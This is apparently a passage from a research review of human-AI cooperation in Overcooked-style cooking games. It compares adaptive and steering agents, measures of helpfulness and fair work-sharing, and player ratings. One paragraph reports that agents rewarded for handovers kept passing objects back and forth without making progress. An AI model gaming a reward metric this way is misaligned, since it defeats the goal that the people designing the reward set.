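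More choice can also be tiring. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, had 20 people make soup with a helper agent. In one version, players could choose any action at each step and had to adapt to the helper. In the other, they followed a set plan, and the screen highlighted the next action in red. Unlike in the settings experiment, the choice was about the player's own plan rather than the partner's.

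People spent an average of 82 seconds on the task with a free choice and 52 seconds with a set plan (p = .03). Everyone finished the soup with the set plan. With a free choice, all ten people who fetched a bowl from their own dispenser finished, but only two of the six who took one from the passing station to fit in with the helper did.

Players also found the free version more mentally demanding. They averaged 3.1 on a scale where 1 meant "most in the free version", 4 meant no difference and 7 meant "most with the set plan". For frustration they averaged 3.35, but that difference could be due to chance in such a small group. Bhambri and colleagues didn't ask which version people liked better.

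The set plan had the obvious advantage of showing people what to do. The free version is also "Case 1" in the questionnaire, which may mean that everyone played it first. If so, practice would explain some of the time they saved later. The study is weak evidence about partners, but it suggests that people don't enjoy every choice. Adjusting a partner once before a round may be pleasant partly because it leaves fewer decisions to make during the round.

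The settings experiment can't fully separate how much players enjoyed choosing from how much they liked the behaviour they chose. The analysis controls for the partner's settings, so the adjustable partner's advantage doesn't come only from players picking settings that everyone likes. But players may have picked settings that suited their own tastes. Someone who likes delivering soup would enjoy a partner that fills the pots, even if the software had happened to pick those settings.

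An experiment could test whether players value the partner's behaviour itself or being able to choose it. All players would say in advance which settings they want. A third of them would get those settings and know that they had chosen them. Another third would also get the settings they asked for, but would be told that the software had drawn them at random. The rest would get settings that really were random. If the second group enjoyed their partner as much as the first group did, and more than the third, then players want the behaviour, and an agent that could guess their wishes would please them without any controls. If the second group rated their partner no higher than the third, and the first group rated theirs well above both, then players enjoy choosing, and even an agent that guessed very well would be a poor substitute for controls.

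## Partners that adapt and partners that lead

A partner without adjustable settings can fit its plan to the player's, or it can choose a plan and get the player to join in. Researchers have built agents of both kinds, and most scored higher than the agents they were compared with. Players' ratings are less clear, but they don't show that people need a partner to adapt to them, since players clearly liked one agent that has no memory of their earlier actions.

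### What a partner can adapt to

An agent can adapt to several things about a player:

- Skill: with a beginner, the agent fills the pot by itself instead of counting on help. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal state of their CECP agent reflects how skilled its partner is.
- Role: if Maya only brings onions, the agent takes over the dishes and deliveries.
- Route: if Maya walks clockwise, so does the agent, or it steps aside for her, as CEC does.
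- Strategy: if Maya starts leaving onions on the long counter, the agent stops fetching its own and uses hers.

An agent can adapt to its partner within a round or from one round to the next. An agent that needs several rounds to learn about a partner is at a disadvantage with strangers. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compares its own agent, TALENTS, with PACE, one of the agents from the CECP study. With program partners, TALENTS averaged 606 points and PACE 313. The researchers think PACE was too slow because it is designed to adapt between rounds.

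Players can't directly see whether an agent has adapted, because they don't see how it would have played with someone else. An agent that always fetches dishes will seem well adapted to a player who happens to like bringing onions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, players rated CooT, which learns from recent rounds with the same player, only slightly more adaptive than MEP, which doesn't.

It can also be hard to tell who adapted to whom. An agent follows if it changes its plan to suit the player, and leads if it commits to a plan and the player changes theirs. Either way, the two end up working together, and players may not notice that they changed their own plans.

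### Matching the player's strategy

Zhao and colleagues built an agent called MESH that recognises a player's strategy and plays the same one. They took the 2019 recordings of people playing in pairs and reduced each round to a sequence of steps: picking up or putting down an onion, a dish or a soup, and serving. They compressed these sequences with a statistical model, then used a clustering program to group pairs that had divided and ordered the steps in similar ways. For example, one person might do all the onions, or both might do whatever was needed next. The researchers then trained a separate agent, or "expert", to play in the style of each group.

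During a round, each expert predicts the player's next move. Suppose an expert gives "left" a probability of 70% and "up" 20%, and the player moves up. The expert's error is 0.5, the gap between its likeliest move and the move the player made. MESH adds up these errors, counting recent ones more heavily, and gives each of the *K* experts a weight:

weight = (1 − the expert's share of the total error) / (*K* − 1)

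If two experts have errors of 1.5 and 0.5, their weights are 25% and 75%. They then vote on MESH's next move with those weights.

The more strategies there are, the less weight this formula lets MESH give to any one of them. An expert that has predicted every move perfectly still gets at most half the vote if there are three experts, and at most a quarter if there are five. MESH may therefore play a blend of strategies even when the player's own strategy is obvious.

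In each of the five kitchens, all 125 players played a one-minute round with MESH and another with the 2019 agent that had trained with an imitation of human play. Zhao and colleagues predicted that pairs with MESH would deliver more soup and have better timing, and that players would prefer MESH and rate the teamwork as more fluent.

| Kitchen | More soup | Both partners active for longer | Higher fluency rating | Preferred |
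|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | MESH | MESH | MESH | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | – | MESH | MESH | – |
| Coordination Ring | – | – | – | 2019 agent |
| Forced Coordination | MESH | MESH | MESH | MESH |
| Counter Circuit | – | MESH | – | – |

*A dash means no significant difference. From Zhao and colleagues.*

The timing hypothesis had the most support. MESH also stood idle less than the 2019 agent in every kitchen, and players were idle less overall. But being busy doesn't necessarily help, as the pacing agent showed. In Counter Circuit, both partners were active for longer with MESH, yet they didn't deliver significantly more soup and players didn't rate the teamwork higher.

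The preference hypothesis held only in Forced Coordination, where, judging by the test statistic, 86 of the 125 players chose MESH. In Coordination Ring, 79 chose the other agent, although neither the scores nor the fluency ratings differed significantly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the differences between the agents may have been too subtle for players to notice. That could be true in the three kitchens with no clear favourite, but a 79 to 46 split would be very unlikely if players were guessing.

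A better explanation for the ring may be that MESH recognises strategies from the order of the jobs, not the route, so it could match a player's role and still go round the wrong way. A blend of experts that favour different directions could also turn back halfway. The study didn't count collisions, so this is only a guess.

A partner that plays the same strategy as the player isn't always best, either. When Zhao and colleagues paired their experts with one another, some did better with an expert trained on a different strategy.

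### Four minutes to get to know a player

TALENTS also sorts players into types, but it learns the types from recordings of programs playing. A network compresses 50 time steps of play into eight numbers and uses them to predict the next 50 moves, so partners with similar plans get similar numbers. A clustering program divides the partners into types. The agent then trains with generated partners of every type and is given each partner's type.

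When TALENTS plays with a person, it has to infer the player's type. After each step, it lowers the weight of the types that predicted the player's move badly, then shares 40% of the total weight equally among all the types. With four types, none falls below 10%, so a type that seemed wrong can recover quickly when the player changes strategy. The researchers tested this by replacing a program partner with a different one halfway through a round. A version without the sharing step didn't adjust to the new partner and earned less in the second half.

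They then recruited 119 people for a harder version of the game, with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. Each person was assigned one of three kitchens and played a four-minute round there with each of three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA and a "best response" agent trained only to score well with a population of partners. GAMMA also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into types. All the agents had to act at about human speed, three or four moves a second.

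After each round, players filled in questionnaires about workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and the best response agent. Players also rated it significantly better than the best response agent on fluency and trust, but not significantly better than GAMMA on either. There were apparently no clear differences in workload, coordination or satisfaction.

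TALENTS scored higher than GAMMA, but players did not clearly rate it higher. This may be partly because there was less data on ratings. After the researchers excluded inactive players and those who failed attention checks, their statistics imply that the analysis of scores included 86 people and the analysis of ratings only 64.

One item on the fluency scale was about whether the team's fluency had improved over time, which comes close to asking about adaptation. The researchers report only the result for the whole scale, so it's unclear whether players noticed TALENTS getting better at working with them.

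### A partner that is easy to adapt to

People are usually better than agents at adapting. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) argues that an agent should therefore also be easy for people to adapt to. In the paper's agent, HA2, a manager network chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish from the counter, and a worker network makes the moves.

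In training, the worker earns 1 point for completing its assigned subtask and loses 1 for doing something else. Its reward doesn't depend on the partner, so training doesn't encourage odd habits, such as holding an onion until the partner stands on a certain square. The manager earns points for delivered soup but can't control the worker's path. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues expected this design to produce an agent that concentrates on the task and is easier to understand.

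HA2 responds only to the seven-by-seven grid of squares it can currently see. The researchers tried adding memory, but those versions scored lower. HA2 can fetch a dish when a visible pot is nearly full, but it can't learn over a round that its partner hates fetching dishes.

The researchers trained one version with an imitation of human play and compared it with BCP, which trains the same way but without the two parts. They trained another version with an FCP population and compared it with FCP. Each player played an 80-second round with each agent of one pair in every kitchen and then said which they preferred.

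| | HA2 and BCP | HA2 and FCP |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 47 | 24 |
| Higher score | HA2 | HA2 |
| Choices in favour of HA2 | 58% | 65% |
| HA2 rated significantly higher for | Being understandable, intelligent, cooperative | The same, plus fluency, trust and helping players adapt to the task |

*From Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues.*

Players scored higher with HA2 and also preferred it, though the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. The paper reports p-values of .007 and .0000018, but if each player made five choices, a standard test against 50/50 chance gives about .02 and .001. Even that test treats one player's five choices as if they came from five people. It's also unclear whether players liked HA2 because they understood it or because they delivered more soup with it.

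Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues noticed that both agents trained with imitations of people got better ratings than their FCP counterparts, although they generally scored lower. They suggest that practising with human-like partners makes an agent more pleasant to play with. But a different group of players rated each kind of agent, so the groups may just have used the rating scale differently. In Strouse and colleagues' study, players who compared FCP and BCP directly slightly preferred FCP.

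### When both partners adapt

Two partners who are both eager to adapt can get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Suppose Maya and an agent have started on different dishes. At each new attempt, either of them may switch to the dish the other was making. They will match only if exactly one of them switches. If Maya switches with probability *p* and the agent with probability *q*, the chance of a match is

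*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

| How often Maya switches | Agent never switches | Agent always switches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |

*Chance that they match on the next attempt.*

An agent should lead players who tend to follow and adapt to players who tend to lead, because if both partners always switch to the other's strategy, they never match.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for a version of the game in which a pair can make any of three salads. Each player has to add one of the two ingredients, and they can't talk, so they have to agree on a salad by watching each other.

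NestRL's training has three levels. The researchers first wrote simple partners that always make the same salad. They then trained a second group of agents with these partners. Those agents learned to wait, committing to a salad after their partner in 85.5% of attempts. The researchers then froze the waiting agents and trained NestRL with them. NestRL learned to go first, since otherwise both partners would keep waiting. With waiting agents it had not trained with, it committed first in 79.6% of attempts, and when it did, the partner's first ingredient fitted NestRL's salad 84% of the time.

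When some of the partners could make only certain salads, NestRL learned to probe them by picking up one ingredient and holding it. Partners that could use the ingredient typically responded after 12 time steps, and those that couldn't took 29. When the ingredient didn't suit the partner, NestRL switched in 61% of cases. The pair succeeded in only 21% of the cases with a switch and in none of those without one. Biswas and colleagues report this behaviour only with program partners.

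Twenty-five people played two rounds with NestRL and two with PACE. A round consisted of five attempts of up to 40 seconds each.

| | NestRL | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Salads delivered | 79.6% | 52.0% |
| The agent adapted to me | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| The agent was proactive | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| The team was successful | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| I felt rushed | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| I felt discouraged or irritated | 4.3 | 6.2 |

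*Ratings from 1 to 7, with shortened wording. From Biswas and colleagues.*

All these differences are significant except that in proactiveness (p = .071). Pairs with NestRL also delivered more often as a round went on, while pairs with PACE hardly improved. People and NestRL therefore seem to have settled on a salad instead of repeatedly switching to match each other.

Surprisingly, players rated an agent that had learned to lead as much more adaptive. The agent may have followed people more than it had followed programs, or players may have switched to its salad, seen the two of them working together and credited the agent with adapting. The recordings of the games could settle this, because they show who first picked up an ingredient of the delivered salad and who had changed plans since the last attempt. Biswas and colleagues report those figures only for games between programs.

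The ratings may also simply reflect success. NestRL's lead in adaptiveness was almost the same size as its lead in perceived success. Players had good reason to care about success because they earned a bonus of about 63 cents for a round only if they delivered all five salads.

PACE was also at a disadvantage because it had trained only with partners that don't adapt. When the researchers trained it with waiting agents as well, its success rate with adaptive programs rose from 56% to 83%, about the same as NestRL's. People might have liked that version as much as NestRL.

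### Steering a team

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) train an agent to move the whole team towards a better way of working. Their method, influence-based team steering (IBTS), uses only games between programs.

They first train a pool of varied teams, with extra reward for actions that make a useful next step by a teammate more likely, such as putting an onion where someone else can reach it. A second network learns to recognise which teams in the pool a stretch of play resembles. Each team *m* has a quality score *S*(*m*) from 0 to 1, based on its points. If *p*(*m*) is how strongly the current play resembles team *m*, the quality of the play is

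*Q* = sum of *p*(*m*) × *S*(*m*)

Suppose three teams have quality scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If the current play resembles theirs by 50%, 30% and 20% respectively, *Q* is 0.48. If those figures change to 20%, 30% and 50% a few steps later, *Q* rises to 0.72. In training, the steering agent gets a bonus proportional to that increase of 0.24. The formula doesn't account for whether a teammate likes the new way of working.

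Ten people played alone with the agents, and another 20 played in pairs, with one agent joining each pair. Everyone played with IBTS, MEP and GAMMA in three kitchens: Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, where players have to pass things along a chain. Players weren't allowed to talk, and the game advanced only after everyone had chosen a move.

| | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
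| Pipeline, one person | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479 | 435 | 423 |

*Average points in the two settings where IBTS scored significantly higher, from Sheng and Paleja.*

The result for one person in Pipeline is quite convincing despite the small group. The p-value for the comparison with GAMMA is the lowest the test can give with ten players, so all ten must have scored more with IBTS. In the other four settings, scores with IBTS were not significantly higher than with either of the other agents.

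Players rated each agent's fluency, trustworthiness and share of the work, and their own satisfaction. Sheng and Paleja say that players generally rated IBTS more favourably than the other two agents, but they report no significance tests. Players answered only once per agent, after all three kitchens, so the ratings can't show whether people liked IBTS more in the kitchens where it helped most. In the teams of three, players still trusted their human teammate more than any agent.

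Sheng and Paleja conclude that the higher scores didn't come with much worse ratings. That seems fair, but the questionnaire had no question about whether players felt pushed around. The researchers also warn that a steering agent could put points before people's preferences, or disrupt the way two people already work together.

### Do people want a partner that adapts?

| Agent | How it deals with the player | Score | Players' opinion |
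|---|---|---|---|
| MESH | Matches the player's strategy | Higher in 2 of 5 kitchens | More fluent in 3 kitchens, preferred in 1, less preferred in 1 |
| TALENTS | Responds to the player's type | Higher than both rivals | More fluent and trusted than one rival |
| HA2 | Responds only to what it can see now | Higher than both rivals | Preferred, and easier to understand |
| NestRL | Goes first with programs | Higher | More adaptive, less frustrating |
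| IBTS | Steers towards high-scoring play | Higher in 2 of 6 settings | No clear difference |

*Only statistically significant differences count as higher or more.*

The preference results don't suggest that people mainly want a partner that adapts to them. MESH, which adapts to the player as TALENTS does, has the weakest record on preference, while HA2, which can't learn anything about a player, won a clear majority of choices against FCP. However, the rivals differed from study to study, and MESH might have done better with longer rounds, since a minute leaves little time to recognise a strategy and benefit from it.

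Players value partners that seem to adapt, or at least they rate partners they like as adaptive. In the NestRL study and the earlier studies of CooT, CEC and CECP, the agent that players found most adaptive also did well on their other ratings. A halo effect could produce this pattern even if players didn't care about adaptation.

None of the human studies compared an agent with a version of itself that couldn't adapt. Researchers could do this with TALENTS by feeding it the guesses it had made about another player. This version would have the same skills and change its behaviour as often, but it would be adapting to someone else. If players rated both versions equally, they would not be responding to the adaptation itself.

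An adaptive partner might also be hard to predict, because it may drop a habit just as the player has learned to rely on it. The evidence is thin. Zhao and colleagues asked players whether they could predict MESH but combined the answer with three others. TALENTS scored higher than the best response agent on a trust scale that includes an item on whether the partner was reliable and predictable, so its changes of plan probably didn't bother people much. Of the five agents, only HA2 has a separate result for being easy to understand, and it doesn't adapt in this way.

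A leading partner may also help beginners but annoy experts. A beginner often has no plan and would probably be like the Maya who switches 80% of the time, while an expert may be more like the one who switches 20% of the time. The players in Bhambri and colleagues' study finished their soup faster when instructions appeared on the screen, which suggests that inexperienced people can benefit from being led, although these instructions didn't come from a partner.

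The studies of leading agents provide little evidence about this difference. Only six of the 25 people in the NestRL study had never played Overcooked, too few for a useful comparison, and everyone practised for 11 attempts before playing with the agents. Sheng and Paleja let people practise for as long as they liked. A player who welcomes a lead in the first round may also have their own plan by the tenth, but nobody played with the same agent for more than about seven minutes in NestRL's salad task or three games with IBTS.

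## Helpfulness and the sharing of work

An agent can lead or adapt well and still leave most of the cooking to the player. The team score measures only how much soup the team makes, but people who call a partner helpful may mean that it makes a lot of soup, that it does its fair share, or that it uses what they offer, such as an onion left on the counter.

### Soup, shares and offers

Researchers have asked players about their AI partner's helpfulness in several ways. The questionnaire in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* had an item on whether the agent contributed to the team's success. Sheng and Paleja asked people who played with their steering agent whether they had to "carry the weight". *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) asked whether the partner had responded to the player's attempts to work with it.

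An agent that makes more soup is not always more helpful. Yu and colleagues found in early tests that players often felt uncomfortable with an agent that was much faster than they were and left them little to contribute. The researchers slowed their agents down by adding seven idle steps before each move. This probably reduced the amount of soup made, but it left more for the players to do.

A fair share of the work is hard to define. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) discusses fairness in terms of workload, ability and preference. Suppose Maya is quick at fetching onions but hates doing it. She should fetch half the onions if fairness means equal work, all of them if each player should do what they are best at, and none if each should do what they like. In the paper's experiments, a simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating jobs to a participant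 and a teammate. A formula that combined ability and preference didn't always match what participants considered fair. The two experiments had six and seven participants, too few to settle which definition is best.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, provide better evidence that people care about how the work is shared. In their study, 287 people each worked with an AI agent to catch moving targets for a shared score. Each person played with two of five agents and chose the one they preferred, once with few targets on the screen and once with many, in either order. Neither the player's own score nor the agent's had a clear effect on the choice. People preferred agents whose individual score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than being ahead of it. However, the screen showed both individual scores, whereas Overcooked players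 normally see only the shared score and have to judge from memory who did more.

When two people plan work together, they may try to keep their total effort low rather than share it equally. *Computing Joint Action Costs* tested both possibilities and found that partners keep the total low. In the *Rationality in Joint Action* experiment, a person passing an object could similarly shorten either their own path or the pair's. In Counter Circuit, putting an onion on the long counter also saves the pair effort, provided the partner takes it.

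### Making up for an unhelpful agent

Suppose Maya plays two rounds in Counter Circuit. In the first, the agent cooks every onion she puts on the counter and delivers the soup. In the second, the agent ignores her onions and slowly makes one soup by itself. Maya soon stops using the counter and makes three soups alone.

| | Agent that takes her onions | Agent that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Soups | 4 | 4 |
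| Points | 80 | 80 |
| Maya's "interact" moves | 24 | 27 |
| The agent's "interact" moves | 36 | 9 |
| Onions Maya carries around the counter | 0 | 9 |

*An invented example, which leaves out any onions Maya offers in vain.*

The second agent did a quarter of the work, but a researcher who recorded only the score would rate the two agents equally. Something like this probably happened in the CooT study, where the imitation agent scored far worse than MEP when paired with programs but nearly as well as MEP when paired with people.

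Counting each player's moves would be enough to identify this agent as unhelpful, but not every unhelpful agent. If an agent ignored the onions Maya offered and made two soups by itself while she made the other two, their shares of the work would be equal even though her offers were wasted. To detect this, researchers have to check whether one player's actions affected the other's.

### Required and optional cooperation

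A player sometimes has to use what the partner provides. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) use the term "required cooperation" for problems that a group can solve but none of its members could solve alone. For example, delivering a parcel may require both a truck and a plane because the truck can't fly. Checking whether a problem requires cooperation can be extremely hard in general, but it's easy in a small kitchen.

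By this definition, cooperation is required in Forced Coordination but optional in Counter Circuit, where one cook can make soup alone. If a pair delivers soup in Forced Coordination, at least one cook must have used the other's help. In Counter Circuit, two cooks who constantly pass things to each other could get the same score as two who never do.

### How to count help

Biswas and colleagues wanted a measure that would tell these two pairs of cooks apart. They begin by translating the game into STRIPS, a notation for planning problems from 1971. It describes the kitchen as a list of facts and each action by the facts it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false:

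| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya puts an onion on the counter | Maya has the onion | The onion is on the counter | Maya has the onion |
| The agent picks it up | The onion is on the counter | The agent has the onion | The onion is on the counter |
| The agent puts it in a pot | The agent has the onion | The onion is in the pot | The agent has the onion |

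*Simplified: where the players stand and whether the counter has room are left out.*

Software then looks for an interdependence, which is a pair of actions by different players in which the first makes true what the second needs. In symbols,

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's later action)

where "add" stands for the facts an action makes true and "pre" for the facts it needs. Maya's first action makes it true that the onion is on the counter, and the agent needs this to pick the onion up, so these two actions form a pair. Maya is the giver and the agent is the receiver. The agent's two actions don't form a pair, since the same player does both.

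An interdependence is constructive if it meets two conditions:

- It reaches the goal, so the object ends up in a delivered soup.
- It doesn't loop. The giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver didn't have it in that state before.

If the agent cooks Maya's onion and somebody delivers the soup, the pair meets both conditions and counts as one constructive interdependence.

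Now suppose the agent picks up the onion and puts it back on the counter. Maya takes it, walks around to the pot, and later delivers the soup. There are two interdependent pairs this time, one with Maya as the giver and one with the agent. Both reach the goal, because the onion ends up in a delivered soup. But the first pair loops because Maya gets back the onion she gave away, and the second loops because Maya, now the receiver, had already held the onion. The count of constructive interdependencies is zero, which seems right because the agent only delayed her.

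It's a loop only if the object comes back in the same state. If Maya puts an empty dish on the counter and the agent fills it with soup and hands it back, that isn't a loop, because the dish has changed.

Without the rule about loops, an agent could raise the count by repeatedly handing over the same onion. This is a risk if developers use such a count as a training reward, as Biswas and colleagues have begun to do with theirs. When Sheng and Paleja rewarded agents directly for handovers, the agents sometimes kept exchanging objects without getting closer to making a soup.

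The measure also leaves out a lot that players might call help. An agent that backs out of Maya's way gives her no object, so its action doesn't count. Onions in an unfinished soup don't count either, even if the two worked well together before time ran out.

It is less clear how the software treats players who share a pot. If Maya puts in the last onion and the agent later collects the soup, her action made the agent's possible, so the two actions should form a pair under the general definition. However, the paper's cooking examples all involve objects on counters.

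### What agents did with people's onions

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people at their university and used five for a pilot, which left 31 for the main study. Almost two thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked. Participants played 16 rounds with different trained copies of COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. Biswas and colleagues describe the task in one place as delivering three soups and in another as delivering one soup within 60 seconds, but the best pairs scored 120 points, or six soups.

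The researchers counted constructive interdependencies and "trigger" actions, such as putting an onion on the counter, that could have started one. They treated a person's trigger actions as attempts to cooperate and reported how many the agent didn't take up.

| Agent | Kitchen | Points | Constructive interdependencies | Attempts not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
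| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | Forced Coordination | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

*Averages with human partners, from Biswas and colleagues.*

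In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, agents ignored 70% to 98% of people's attempts. In Forced Coordination they ignored only 37% to 41%.

The figures for Counter Circuit may exaggerate how unresponsive the agents were. A player who puts down an onion to free their hands for a dish isn't offering it, but the software would presumably count this as an attempt. Even in Forced Coordination, over a third of the attempts failed. Some of those were probably spare onions that the agent didn't need yet. So the difference between the kitchens is more informative than either set of figures alone.

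A test with a scripted partner avoids most of this problem, and it still suggests that the agents are bad at recognizing an offer. In Counter Circuit, the researchers paired each agent with a simple program that put onions on the counter only so that the other player could cook them. COLE ignored 89% of the program's attempts and MEP 76%, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered no soup. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, compared with about 4.4 when both players followed the passing strategy. For MEP the figures were 0.83 and about 6.6.

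### Does the score reveal a helpful agent?

Biswas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between score and constructive interdependence in Forced Coordination, but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation where cooperation is required but not where it is optional.

The high correlation is not very surprising, because every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish, and all four have to cross from one room to the other. The measure counts these transfers only if the soup is delivered. Each delivered soup should therefore add four constructive interdependencies and 20 points, however well the partners work together. The averages in the table fit this almost exactly, with between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. If anything, it is surprising that the correlation isn't closer to 1.

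In Counter Circuit, the same calculation gives 0.5 per soup for COLE, 0.4 for MEP, 0.7 for HSP and 0.9 for FCP. At least half of the soups people made with COLE therefore involved no constructive interdependence. Either one player usually made the whole soup, or the software didn't count players who shared a pot.

The correlation of 0.19 means that the number of constructive interdependencies explains only about 4% of the variation in scores. This supports the main claim that a good score in this kitchen doesn't show that the partners helped each other. But most of the counts were probably close to zero, and a measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything.

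The score gave some indication of how responsive the agents were. In Counter Circuit, COLE had the highest average score with people and ignored the smallest share of their attempts, while FCP had the lowest score and ignored the largest share. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, but ignoring people's onions may lower both the score and people's goodwill, and people may only partly make up for it.

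### What the players thought

After each round, players rated six statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). In Counter Circuit, ratings averaged 3.33 for whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work with it and 3.31 for whether it had tried to work with them, both slightly above the neutral 3 (p = .003 and .006). However, the tests treat the 169 ratings as if each came from a different person, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. In a comparison of 24 people's ratings, the partners seemed more responsive in Forced Coordination (p = .035), where the software also recorded fewer ignored attempts.

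Players in Counter Circuit were therefore mildly positive about partners that had ignored most of their attempts. Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on ratings alone, and note that not everyone wanted to cooperate. But it could equally be a warning against relying on the count of ignored attempts. If a player fills one pot and the agent goes to fill the other, the player may feel that the agent has responded, even though neither has passed the other an object. A player who put down an onion just to get it out of the way would have no reason to complain when the agent left it there.

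The paper doesn't report averages for the other four statements, or separate ratings for COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. The researchers said they wanted to find out whether rounds with more constructive interdependence also felt more like teamwork to the players, but they don't report that comparison. They have the data to make it, ideally between rounds with the same player and score. Constructive interdependence is a reasonable measure of one kind of help, but there is no direct evidence yet that it makes players like an agent more.

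### Who delivers the soup?

The division of work can also change while the score stays the same. In the CoGrid study, McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 29 people to play 20 rounds each in Cramped Room with the same self-play agent, and kept 23 after removing those who were inactive or had left the page. The number of soups per round didn't change significantly over the session, but the human players delivered a growing share of them.

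Pairs of people who played the same 20 rounds together steadily improved. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people with the agent were probably learning too, but that the score didn't reflect it because the agent could do most of the work alone. The reverse happened in Maya's second round, when a capable person made up for a poor agent.

McDonald and Gonzalez think that people were more inclined to deliver soup than to fill the pot. Delivering may be more satisfying because that is when the score goes up. Some players in the settings experiment similarly preferred a partner that specialised in onions and left the deliveries to them. But everyone in the CoGrid study played with the same trained agent, and people may have taken over deliveries because that was the easiest job to fit around how the agent played.

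Deliveries are also a poor measure of how much each player does. A player who leaves the onions to the agent makes only three of the nine "interact" moves in a soup but gets credit for the whole delivery. A person could go from delivering none of the soups to delivering all of them while still making only a third of these moves.

After the last round, the researchers also asked participants about each partner's contribution, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Those answers would show whether people who delivered most of the soup thought they had done most of the work, and whether they minded.

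### Is it bad to work separately?

Two cooks who each make their own soup may work quickly and get along well, so an agent with low constructive interdependence isn't necessarily a bad partner.

Some of Biswas and colleagues' own results support this. In Counter Circuit, two copies of COLE scored 120 points with about 10 constructive interdependencies, and two copies of HSP scored the same with fewer than 2. When the researchers paired the agents with a program that imitates people, MEP scored 140 with about 1 interdependency, and COLE scored 100 with 7.5. HSP and MEP matched or beat COLE without passing onions much, even though passing ought to be the better strategy in this kitchen.

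People can also enjoy a partner that keeps its distance. One player of the target-catching game liked that an agent had stayed mostly in another part of the screen, because they didn't feel crowded. Divide, one of the agents in that game, went only after targets in the half of the screen where the player wasn't. When there were many targets, people chose it over other agents 68% of the time, more often than any other agent, but with few targets they chose it only 49% of the time. Separate work may be most agreeable when there is enough for both partners to do. If so, players should mind it less in Counter Circuit, which has two pots, than in Cramped Room, which has one.

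Divide did respond to the player, though, by moving its boundary as the player moved and never chasing a target the player had already picked. Another agent, Ignorant, planned its route without regard to the player and often took targets the player was heading for. It had the best team score when there were few targets, but people chose it only 20% of the time in that case, and 23% when there were many. Since both agents worked on their own, people seem to have disliked Ignorant for ignoring what they were doing.

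But people sometimes want to work together even when they earn less by doing so. In *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly* (Curioni, Voinov and colleagues, 2022), people cleared boxes from a touchscreen either alone or with a partner. Working together meant tapping each box at the same moment as the partner and getting half the points. In three experiments, people chose to work together 76%, 75% and 86% of the time. Enjoying the challenge of coordination doesn't fully explain this, because when other people chose between using one hand and coordinating both of their own, they chose both hands only 28% and 35% of the time.

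These partners were people, so a participant may have wanted to be friendly or to let the other person score. It's unclear whether anyone would give up points to cook with a program. If people would, an agent that works separately could be efficient and still disappoint them.

Players of Overcooked also differ in what they want. One of Strouse's players wanted a partner to stick to one job, and another wanted it to accept things handed to it. An agent could satisfy both by working on its own until the player puts something useful on the counter, and then taking it. Such an agent might have a low count of constructive interdependencies with the first player and a high count with the second. The share of real offers an agent accepts is therefore a more useful measure than the total number of handovers.

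## Perceived competence, trust and warmth

A player may want another round with an agent because it plays well, because it seems to play well, because they trust its decisions, or because it seems to mean well. These reasons usually occur together in the cooking game, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Studies of two other games, Hanabi and Coins, separated some of them.

### Being good, seeming good and meaning well

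Five qualities are easy to confuse:

- Measured skill is how much the agent actually adds to the score.
- Perceived competence is how good the player thinks the agent is.
- Trust is the player's expectation that the agent will help when they can't be sure of it and have something to lose.
- Human-likeness is how much the agent seems to behave like a person.
- Warmth is how far the agent seems to mean well, which includes caring about the player's interests.

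According to *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), people judge competence by how well someone performs a task, and occasional failures don't necessarily change that judgment. They judge warmth by intentions, such as wanting to help, so perceived warmth depends less on performance.

Suppose the pot in Cramped Room holds two onions and Maya is bringing the third. The agent leaves to fetch a dish, which is a good move, but if Maya thinks it has wandered away, she will underrate its competence. If it grabs every finished soup just before she reaches it, she may find the agent competent but rather cold.

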